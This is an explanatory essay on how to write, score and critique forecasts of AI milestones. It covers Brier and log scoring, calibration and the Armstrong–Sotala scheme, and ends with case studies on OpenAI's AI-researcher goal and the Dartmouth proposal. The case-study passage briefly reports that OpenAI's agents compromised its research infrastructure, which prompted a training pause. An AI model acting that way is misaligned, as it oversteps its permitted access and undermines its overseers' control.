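# Decomposing, judging and improving forecasts of AI milestones

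## What a forecast of an AI milestone is and how it is scored

A forecast of an AI milestone is a statement about whether, or when, artificial intelligence will reach a stated achievement. The achievement can be small and exact, such as a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), or as large as human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. People have made such forecasts since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to reach a 30% pass rate on his conversation test by 2000. Since then, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have made predictions for the arrival of AI that range from very soon to never.

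*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. A statement qualifies if believing it should change which outcomes a person expects. This definition covers conditional claims and proofs of impossibility as well as dates. For example, it makes the law of conservation of energy a prediction that every attempt to build a perpetual motion machine will fail. But "AI will change everything" hardly qualifies, because almost no future would count against it.

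### Dates, probabilities and distributions

The simplest forecast of timing is a single date, such as 2032, but a date alone is ambiguous. It may be the forecaster's median (the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived), the single most likely year, or the earliest year that wouldn't surprise them. A probability by a date, such as "40% by the end of 2030", removes that ambiguity and is enough to score. A full distribution gives a probability for every date. One forecaster's distribution might include 10% by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2050, while another's might include 10% by 2031, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2033. Both would answer "2032" if asked for a date, but they disagree about how likely the milestone is to still be missing in 2045.

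Even the way of asking for a distribution affects the answer. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains that the group's surveys of AI researchers ask half the respondents for probabilities at fixed years and the other half for years at fixed probabilities. The two halves should agree on average, but AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that in 2016 both AI experts and online crowd workers gave later forecasts when the question fixed the year. Nobody knows which framing is more reliable.

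### Turning a claim into a question

Take the claim "AI will do a programmer's job by 2030". It sounds definite, but two people could watch the same decade unfold and disagree about whether it came true. What it lacks is resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. Here are two ways to supply them:

- Wording A: By 31 December 2030, will a company that develops AI models, or a news outlet reporting on it, state that AI writes at least 80% of the company's production code?
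- Wording B: Will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics count at least 50% fewer employed software developers in 2030 than in 2025?

Wording A has already resolved "yes". In June 2026, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported that Claude was writing 80% of the production code at Anthropic, its developer. Wording B can't resolve until the 2030 figures come out, but the evidence so far points to "no". *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) examined news stories of AI-driven software layoffs and found a different explanation each time, such as overhiring during the pandemic or an activist investor demanding cuts. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic was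 still hiring, though a smaller share of the posts were junior technical ones.

The gap between the wordings has an economic cause. Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools and found that coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With AI agents, human code review was the bottleneck. So a forecaster could be right about the share of code that AI writes and badly wrong about the number of programmers employed.

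Wording A is also ambiguous. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would probably be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. He didn't say whose code, or what counted as code. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assessed the forecast, charitably treating it as a claim about Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the lines that staff merged into shared code bases. If scripts that were run once and thrown away are also counted, the share was probably closer to 90%. These are an outsider's estimates, based partly on private conversations with employees, but they differ because they define code differently, and better data wouldn't change that. The same problem affects comparisons between companies. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) sets Google's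 figure beside a survey in which technology professionals put the share at 42%, but the survey's question also covered code that AI had only "significantly assisted".

Good forecasters therefore start by reading the rules for how a question will be resolved. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes forecasting whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. Mayland is a superforecaster, a person picked for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics. The question left the decision on what counted as "solved" to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize and waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. Even a correct proof published in 2026 could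 not count by the end of 2027, so Mayland lowered his forecast to 2%. He warns that a loose question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Here, a panellist who missed the rule would have been forecasting whether AI would help produce a proof, while Mayland was mostly forecasting whether the institute would accept one in time.

### The Brier score and the log score

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the stated probability into a number. Write p for the probability and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it doesn't. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, set out the two best-known rules for yes-or-no events:

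Brier score = (p − x)²

Log score = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Lower is better under both formulas, but conventions vary enough to cause mistakes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the first rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added together the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) flips the sign so that higher is better. Most recent work treats lower as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

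Suppose that Ines gives a 30% chance to some AI system passing some benchmark this year, and Tom gives it 70%.

| Forecaster | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Log, event doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (30%) | 0.49 | 1.204 | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| Tom (70%) | 0.09 | 0.357 | 0.49 | 1.204 |

If the system passes, Tom wins, but that is only weak evidence that he is the better forecaster. Even if Ines's probability were exactly right, Tom would still win three times in ten.

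Could Ines improve her prospects by stating something other than what she believes? Brier worried about exactly this, which he called "playing the system": weather forecasters could find it easier to study the scoring formula than the weather. Let q be the probability Ines really believes and p the one she states. By her own lights, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

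Ines's report has no effect on the last term. The term (p − q)² is never negative and reaches zero only when p = q, so she minimizes her expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 10% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 70% raises it to 0.37. The log score has the same property, because the slope of its expected value, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. With the same 30% belief, her expected log score is 0.611 if she reports 30% and 0.765 if she reports 10%.

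Statisticians call a rule like this proper because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper, such as scoring by the plain distance between p and x, without the squaring. Ines's expected score is then q + p(1 − 2q), or 0.3 + 0.4p, so she does best by saying 0%. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that this linear rule always pushes a forecaster to say 0% or 100%, unless they believe the probability is exactly 50%.

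The two proper rules differ sharply for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 1%, the Brier score is 0.980 and the log score is 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier score would barely change, to 0.998, while the log score would rise to 6.9. At 0%, the Brier score is 1 and the log score is infinite, which makes any average that includes it infinite too. Whether the infinite penalty is a fault depends on how the score is used. Someone who plans around a forecast has good reason to care about the difference between "one in a hundred" and "never", which hardly affects the Brier score. But an infinite penalty also means that a single typing error can decide a tournament.

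Redwood Research reads Amodei's forecast of "three to six months" as about a 65% chance that the event would happen within six months. It judges from the evidence that the event didn't happen in that time, so Amodei's log score is −ln 0.35, or 1.05. Ines, at 30%, would have scored −ln 0.70, or 0.357. The difference is 0.693 (ln 2, or one bit) because she gave the actual outcome twice the probability that he did.

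The usual rule for scoring a full distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, which also scores single dates on the same scale. Gneiting and Raftery describe it as the sum (strictly, the integral) of the Brier scores at every possible threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2029, 75% by the end of 2030 and 100% by the end of 2031, and it arrives in 2029. Adding the yearly Brier scores gives 0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0 = 0.385. A forecaster who had said only "2031" would score 2, the size of the error in years, because that forecast would be fully confident and wrong at the end of both 2029 and 2030.

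### Calibration and baselines

A score mixes several qualities together. One of them is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. To check it, one groups the forecasts by the probability stated and counts. Here is an invented forecaster with 100 resolved questions:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
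| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% |

This person is overconfident at both ends, and their average Brier score is 0.218. If they had said 20% instead of 10% and 70% instead of 90%, the score would have been 0.198. Brier published an early table of this kind for 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

But a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. In the table, 46 of the 100 events happened, so a person who said 46% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without indicating which events were more likely. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as sharpness subject to calibration, meaning probabilities as close to 0% or 100% as the forecaster can make them while staying calibrated.

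Always forecasting 46% is still useful as a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. It scores 0.248, so the overconfident forecaster beats it by about 12%. Brier made the same comparison with ten rain forecasts. On his doubled scale they scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant forecast of 30%, the share of the ten occasions on which it rained. He pointed out that this comparison slightly favors the baseline, since nobody knows that share in advance. Other common baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". The choice of baseline matters because, as Jolliffe and Stephenson note, the same forecasts can look worse than one unskilled rule and better than another.

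For AI, the most important baseline to compare a forecast with is usually the trend. Mayland also forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide, which was 0.27% at the end of 2024. A "no change" forecast would keep it at 0.27%, while doubling every year would bring it to 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Mayland did a good deal of reading and then submitted exactly the doubling figures. The median expert forecast was 7.3% for 2027. If the experts turn out to be closer, they will have shown knowledge beyond the trend, which a comparison with "no change" could not establish. As Gneiting and Raftery stress, such comparisons are fair only on the same set of questions, because a forecaster who picks easy questions will score well without any skill.

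A baseline built from past cases is a simple use of the outside view, which means forecasting a case from how similar past cases turned out rather than from its own particulars. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that this improves accuracy in at least some domains, but observe that people who use it rarely justify their choice of which cases to group together. The Millennium Prize Problems show how much this choice can change a forecast. When Mayland made his forecast, mathematicians had solved one of the seven since the prize began in 2000. That rate, one solution in roughly 175 problem-years, implies about a 16% chance of solving at least one of the other six in any given five years. But the problems are much older than the prize, with an average age of around a century by Mayland's estimate, and counting from their origins lowers the chance to about 4%. Neither figure accounts for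 AI, and the dispute was over whether past human progress is the right class of cases.

### Biases in the record

Armstrong and colleagues warn that people who grade old forecasts are prone to hindsight bias because they already know the outcome. They become convinced that events could not have gone otherwise and that everyone should have seen them coming. People also misremember their own forecasts as having been right. The remedy is to judge a forecast on what its author could have known and on its original wording, ignoring later clarifications. Amodei's 90% forecast shows why later clarifications are a problem. In autumn 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and moments later, when the interviewer pressed him, that it was true "on many teams". If resolution criteria had been fixed in advance, neither statement would have affected how the forecast was scored.

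The record is also a biased sample of what people believed. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are published more often than late ones. People who expect AI soon are more worried about it, so they write about it, and publishers prefer alarming books. A book's subject can also exclude late dates. If ten authors each wrote a book about the year 2050, and each expected AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expected it before 2050 would mention it. Compilers of predictions add to the bias. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, one dataset recorded a prediction by Kurzweil and nothing by Kapor.

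AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where these pressures are weaker, and very roughly estimated that the pressures shift median dates by less than a decade. A related selection effect may be larger. Optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and researchers make most of the recorded predictions. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this makes the collected dates too early by decades. This second estimate is less reliable because it rests on the gap between different groups' forecasts, which could equally reflect what the specialists know.

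### Why AI milestones are hard to score

Brier's method was developed for forecasts like those of rain, which can be checked every day. AI milestones provide far fewer results to score. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says "90%" on five independent questions has a 41% chance of at least one miss, so a handful of results can't distinguish bad calibration from bad luck.

The questions are also not independent. One strong new model can settle questions about mathematics, coding and science benchmarks in the same month, and a forecaster who was too cautious about one will have been too cautious about all of them. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r, their mean is about as informative as the mean error on n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent questions.

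Slow resolution also delays the feedback forecasters need. Armstrong and colleagues draw on research into expert judgement which found that performance drops steeply when feedback comes late or not at all. A weather forecaster learns the outcome by the next morning, but for the Poincaré conjecture, the only prize problem solved when Mayland spoke, seven years passed between the solution's publication and the Clay Institute's announcement that it had met the conditions. Exact criteria don't always help either, since the easily measured version of a milestone may not be the one people care about. The share of merged code can be counted, but Redwood Research points out that nobody knows how to convert it into how much faster the engineers work. Redwood suggests that AI companies publish forecasts for the next 3 to 12 months with clear resolution criteria, on questions such as which software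 tasks AI will complete on its own and how much it will speed up their engineers.

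## The 2014 scheme for taking AI predictions apart

A scoring rule needs a clear claim and a known outcome, and many predictions about AI have neither. Some are philosophical arguments with no date, and others won't resolve for decades. To judge today how far to trust such a prediction, a reader has to examine what it claims and how its author arrived at it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, set out a procedure for doing this, and their 2014 paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh refined it and tried it on five famous predictions. The reader first classifies the prediction and then applies a set of tools to it.

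### Four types and six methods

Armstrong and colleagues divide predictions into four types, which differ in what it would take to prove them wrong.

| Type | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | The date passes and no AI has done it |
| Scenario | If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow | Someone builds it and people keep their jobs |
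| Plan | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer will produce AI | Someone carries out the plan and it fails |
| Issue or metastatement (a claim about an obstacle to AI, or about the whole field) | Nobody can build AI without a new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge | Someone builds AI without one |

Only the first type has a deadline. A scenario may never be tested because its condition may never come true, and a plan may go untested because nobody funds it. The types also overlap. For example, the brain-scanning plan becomes a timeline if somebody adds a year to it. Armstrong and colleagues accept this and say the scheme is meant to bring clarity, not to force every prediction into a category. The overlap does little harm if the reader notes every type that applies, since each type requires a different test.

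The second classification concerns method. A causal model predicts an outcome from its causes, as when a physicist calculates where a ball will land from its speed and direction. Few people understand the causes of AI progress well enough for that, so many forecasters use a non-causal model, which extends a pattern without explaining it. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The third method, the outside view, can apply to trends as well as single events. For example, one could argue that AI will improve exponentially because it belongs with chips, hard drives and networks, which have all done so.

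The other three methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Some philosophers have argued that AI is impossible, and more careful ones have pointed to a problem that its builders must solve first. Expert judgement fills the gaps in an argument that isn't logically complete, as when a researcher with decades in the field estimates that human-level AI is 20 years away. Non-expert judgement includes the views of journalists, and of chief executives, historians and physicists speaking outside their own fields.

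Most predictions mix these methods, and the weakest one can be hard to see. Suppose an expert says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed, and uses Moore's law to estimate the year they will reach it. The whole forecast depends on the expert's own judgement that this speed is enough for AI, even though the calculation looks like trend extrapolation.

### Extracting a claim that could fail

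The first tool turns a prediction into a statement that events could prove false. Sometimes this only means defining a term. One author predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, so a reader has to work out from that author's paper what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what wouldn't.

Philosophical arguments are harder to test. In 1974 Thomas Nagel argued that bats have mental states, but that humans can never understand what it is like to have them. Armstrong and Sotala derive a testable prediction from this argument. If people could raise a bat's intelligence and develop a common language with it, the conversation about inner experience should eventually reach an impasse.

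The main example is an argument against AI that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961. It starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, which applies to any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic and whose rules a computer could follow. Gödel showed how to build a sentence G that amounts to "there is no proof of G in this system". If the system proved G, it would be proving something false, so a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas argued that a human can see that G is true while a machine running the system cannot, and that AI is therefore impossible.

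This is hard to use as a prediction because Lucas set no limit on what a machine could do, so no achievement by a machine would clearly refute him. Armstrong and colleagues look at the intuition behind the argument, which seems to be that sentences like G cause real trouble for anyone building an AI. They extract from it a weaker claim, that self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs. This claim is more likely to be true, and engineers could find evidence for or against it.

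Lucas could fairly object that he never said this. Armstrong and colleagues expect such objections and don't think they are fatal, because the reasons for believing the argument are also reasons for believing the extracted claim. But evidence about that claim bears only on the intuition, not on the argument itself. If self-reference turned out to cause no trouble, Lucas could still hold that a machine doesn't truly recognize its own G. The extracted claim also has no resolution criteria, since nobody has said how much trouble would count as "a problem".

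The choice of claim therefore depends a good deal on the reader. Armstrong and colleagues warn against abusing this freedom, and cite the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments, whose first tricks are to stretch an opponent's claim and shrink one's own. They advise looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version, though two honest readers can still differ over which version that is.

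Extraction often shows that a claim rules out less than it seemed to. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds, for instance, argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. This still allows for a program that does better than any human in every situation a human will ever meet.

### Finding the hidden assumptions

The second tool examines the reasoning behind the claim. The reader looks for unstated premises that the argument depends on, including ones the author may not have been aware of. Rival experts often make broad arguments without addressing each other's points, so the aim is to find exactly where they disagree.

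Lucas's argument tacitly assumes that a real program on a real machine behaves more like the idealized formal system in Gödel's theorem than like a human being. That system is logically omniscient, meaning that everything provable under its rules counts as already proved. No real program or person is like that. People also regularly contradict themselves and carry on, whereas in standard logic a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Armstrong and Sotala add that nobody has written down the Gödel sentence for a human mind, so nobody knows whether people would pass the test that Lucas sets for machines.

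This replaces the question "is AI possible?" with a much narrower dispute about how real programs resemble formal systems, though it doesn't refute Lucas. Logicians and computer scientists have knowledge relevant to that dispute. The search for assumptions can go too far and turn the prediction into a hundred pages of special cases. Armstrong and Sotala suggest stopping once most parties would agree that their real disagreement is over the listed assumptions.

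Finding an assumption behind a forecast usually makes the forecast less certain. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 80% chance, and a reader notices that the argument works only if chip supplies keep growing, which the reader thinks is 60% likely. The argument then supports a probability of 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. If chip supplies don't keep growing, the argument doesn't apply, and the milestone's chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall probability could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 88%, and the reader needs another argument to narrow that range.

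### Imagining a different history

A trend model has few premises to inspect because it assumes only that a pattern will continue. Armstrong devised a test called counterfactual resiliency for these models. The reader imagines that history had gone differently and asks whether the model would still have worked. The reader may change anything that the model ignores. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual resiliency*, a model fails if a plausible change to history would alter its inputs, and so its prediction, but not the real outcome, or would alter the outcome but not the inputs.

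Armstrong and colleagues apply the test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson treats human history as a series of revolutions (larger brains, hunting, farming, industry), each followed by faster growth than the last. He uses the dates and growth rates of these revolutions to project another about three centuries after the industrial one, with an economy that doubles every week or two. The likely cause would be AI or computer emulations of human brains.

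The model's input dates could easily have been different. A different climate could have delayed farming by thousands of years. Europe might have industrialized much later without its large coal reserves, or the ancient Greeks might have begun a slower industrial revolution. Each change would alter the model's forecast without obviously making AI harder or easier to build. The second kind of failure is just as easy to imagine. If human brains were simpler to preserve and scan, emulations would arrive sooner, but every date in the model would stay the same.

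Moore's law holds up much better. If a leading chip company had gone bankrupt early, or engineers had missed an important manufacturing technique, one would still expect chips to have improved at about the same rate. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that the law mainly needs a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes, two hidden assumptions that the test exposed.

The test shows that Hanson's model conflicts with some other beliefs about the past, but it doesn't prove the model wrong. Someone who thinks that Protestantism was both a historical fluke and essential to the industrial revolution can't also believe that the revolution's date was part of a fixed pattern. Hanson's defenders have to reject one of those two claims about Protestantism.

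How easily history could have changed is itself a matter of judgement, though. After the last ice age, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of one another. That suggests a common cause, and makes the date of farming look less accidental than the test supposes. A trend can also look robust because its causes are poorly understood. Armstrong and colleagues note that it is hard to imagine what would have broken Moore's law, partly because nobody agrees on why it works. Such a trend may be robust, or it may depend on something that nobody has thought of removing.

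### Tying the claim to near-term evidence

Evidence should count for more than all of this reasoning, but Armstrong and Sotala found very little evidence in 2012, because AI predictions concerned a machine that nobody had built or knew how to build. They first concluded that any AI prediction deserves less credence than any prediction in social science, and then called this somewhat too harsh. Some plans can be checked along the way. For whole brain emulation, researchers can measure the necessary progress in scanning and simulation long before anyone copies a human brain. Many forecasters also make smaller predictions with earlier dates, and their success with these is some evidence of their judgement.

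Evidence is much less scarce in 2026 because there are capable AI systems to test. The difficulty now is often deciding which of the many measurements are relevant to the claim.

### Whether the task suits experts

Whatever the earlier tools leave unsettled usually depends on somebody's expertise. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, proposed that the quality of expert judgement depends heavily on the task. Psychologists had reached opposite conclusions about experts, and Shanteau traced this to the fields they chose to study. Those who found serious errors had mostly studied experts on behavior, such as clinical psychologists. Those who found great skill had studied fields like physics, where the subject matter holds still. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce Shanteau's list of the task features that go with good and poor performance. In plainer words, it runs:

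| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They are judging objects | They are judging how people behave |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about what they are looking at |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is hard to predict |
| People allow for some mistakes | People expect hardly any mistakes |
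| The same task comes up again and again | Each task is one of a kind |
| They find out how their judgements turned out | They never find out |
| They can analyze the problem objectively | They have only subjective impressions |
| They can split the problem into parts | They have to judge the problem whole |
| Tools that support the decision are common | Such tools are rare |

Shanteau found real expertise in professions such as livestock judging, astronomy and test piloting, but not in others such as stockbroking, court judging and intelligence analysis. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others. Weather forecasters show the same pattern. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared their forecasts of temperature and of rain or snow, and found that the task made much more difference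 than the forecaster.

Feedback matters most because it is how experts learn which signs to trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which an expert notices a cue and remembers what followed it before. Experts need reliable cues and enough practice, with known results, to learn them. Experienced fire commanders have both, so their sense that a building is about to collapse deserves respect. Stock traders lack reliable cues, because any public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price.

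An expert who never learns how their predictions turned out can't separate good cues from bad ones, but may feel just as sure. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often reflects how consistent a person's information is, even when that information is poor. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain.

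Forecasts of human-level AI mostly have the features in the right-hand column. The event is unique, experts disagree about it, and the result comes decades later, if at all. Armstrong and colleagues place only one feature clearly in the good, left-hand column: everybody expects some errors. But an individual forecaster can give the task more of the good features by breaking the problem into parts or by practicing on related questions that resolve soon.

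Turning one's judgement into an explicit model can also help. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They contained no extra knowledge, but unlike the clinicians, they always gave the same answer to the same case.

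When large groups of experts disagree, Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for objective signs of expert quality, such as a good track record and a willingness to make unambiguous predictions. They admit that these often won't settle the matter. A non-expert's prediction has to be judged on its argument alone, ideally with the author's name hidden. If the name can't be hidden, the reader can imagine that the prediction came from Warren Buffett or the Unabomber and check whether it seems more or less convincing.

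### Grind and insight

Experts also predict some kinds of progress better than others. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is progress that hard work and money can produce, from insight, which requires a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable. For example, video games involve plenty of creative work, and their release dates slip, but rarely by an absurd amount. Moore's law is the extreme case, where the efforts of thousands of engineers average out to a steady curve.

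The example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. (Both papers date it to 1885, but Bernhard Riemann published it in 1859.) In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone would estimate the date of a proof. They took the problem's age as a hint that a solution was probably not close, and thought any forecast would need very wide error bars. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.

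A simplified calculation shows why the error bars should differ. Suppose a grind project has 20 stages, each of which takes a year on average and has a constant chance of finishing at any moment. Suppose an insight problem needs a single idea, which takes 20 years on average and has a constant chance of arriving at any moment. Both have an expected length of 20 years, but the middle 80% of outcomes for the grind project runs from about 14 to 26 years, because quick stages offset slow ones. For the insight problem, it runs from about 2 to 46 years.

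AI could be harder to forecast than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians at least know which statement they have to prove. Nobody can list the insights that human-level AI still needs, if it needs any. The outlook improves if any one of several insights would be enough, and five independent routes like the one above would cut the average wait from 20 years to four. Armstrong and Sotala want good grounds for assuming that such routes exist, or that grind is enough. Many "Moore's law, hence AI" forecasts include no argument that faster computers are sufficient.

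### A current forecast taken through the scheme

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The 2028 goal is still open, so it is a useful test of the scheme.

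It is a timeline because it has a date, and a plan because OpenAI is trying to bring it about. The main method is expert judgement by the people building the system, and the recent improvement of AI agents is a supporting trend.

Extracting a falsifiable claim is difficult, because descriptions of the goal vary. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described a fully autonomous system that runs independent research projects. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a researcher that works "under human supervision". Two days later Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, explained the goal as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. These suggest at least two different questions:

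- Supervised version: By 31 March 2028, will OpenAI state that it has an AI system that advances deep learning research under human supervision?
- Independent version: By the same date, will outside experts agree that an OpenAI system has chosen a research question, done the experiments and produced a publishable result without human help?

The first could resolve "yes" based only on a press release. The second is much harder and closer to what most people would mean by a "legitimate AI researcher". Altman's "plausible" is also too vague to score, since it could mean 20% or 70%.

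One hidden assumption is that nothing will make OpenAI stop. Kahn reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects voluntary slowdowns to become common and thinks progress will increasingly depend on confidence in monitoring. A date set in 2025 may not allow for either. Another hidden assumption is that skill at well-defined tasks will extend to deciding which tasks are worth doing.

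The different-history test can be applied to an event that nearly happened. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Had the damage been worse, the pause might have lasted a year. The researcher would then arrive later even though the trend up to July would look the same, so the trend is not resilient to decisions about safety. Narrower restrictions seem to matter less. When OpenAI limited work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59% in a week, but other models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

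OpenAI says that by its own measurements it met the 2026 goal, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's other findings are more informative, and they support the supervised version far more than the independent one. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

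The task suits experts better than most AI forecasting does. It spans only a few years, its first half has already produced a result, and OpenAI's staff can see data that outsiders can't. But the feedback is flawed because OpenAI set the goal, worked towards it and then judged whether it had succeeded. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. OpenAI's forecast is also partly self-fulfilling, though intentionally so. Success shows that the company can reach a target it has defined, but is weaker evidence that it can predict what AI will be able to do.

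OpenAI could improve the forecast by decomposing it into the six phases of research it already uses to sort its agents' work: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Separate forecasts would show which phases are most uncertain. Building and running look like grind, and the agents are improving at them quickly. Deciding what to work on may need insight, so a narrow range around March 2028 is easier to defend for the supervised version than for the independent one.

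### How much the tools can show

Armstrong and colleagues conclude by recommending the tools, but concede that they "provide only weak evidence" about whether a prediction is reliable. They base this view on their own case studies. By every reasonable standard, the 1955 Dartmouth proposal for AI research deserved more trust than the attacks of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outside critic, but it turned out to be less accurate.

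Even weak evidence should shift a reader's confidence a little, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose that 60% of reliable predictions and 40% of unreliable ones look good under the scheme. A reader who thinks a prediction has a 50% chance of being reliable should raise that to 60% if it looks good. Using all five tools doesn't multiply that gain by five, because a careful author tends to do well on most of them at once. No one knows the true percentages. Estimating them would take a large set of old predictions and assessors who could apply the scheme without knowing how those predictions turned out.

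## The scheme tried on Dartmouth, Dreyfus, Searle and Omohundro

Armstrong and colleagues tried their scheme on five predictions, four of which are plans or philosophical arguments: the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, Hubert Dreyfus's attack on early AI research, John Searle's Chinese room, and Steve Omohundro's claim that AIs would develop dangerous drives. Some of the grades from 2014 no longer hold, because AI can now do things it couldn't do then.

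### The Dartmouth plan

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (August 1955), McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues wanted ten people to spend two months of a summer on a subject they called artificial intelligence. They started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The four researchers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these.

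Armstrong and colleagues classify the Dartmouth proposal as a plan that relies on expert judgement and, implicitly, the outside view. It does well on most of their tests. Of its four proposers, Claude Shannon had founded information theory, Nathaniel Rochester had helped design IBM's 701 computer, Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, and John McCarthy worked on the mathematics of thought. The four split the problem into seven parts, including neural networks and creativity, and admitted that some of their ideas were still vague.

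Their confidence seems to have depended on several unstated assumptions:

- They had often turned hard problems into simple models that worked, and they took intelligence to be another problem of that kind.
- They trusted human intuition about which tasks are hard. Computers could already do calculations that took people great skill, so reading English didn't look especially difficult.
- They thought that if they could capture part of a concept in a formal model, they could capture the rest.
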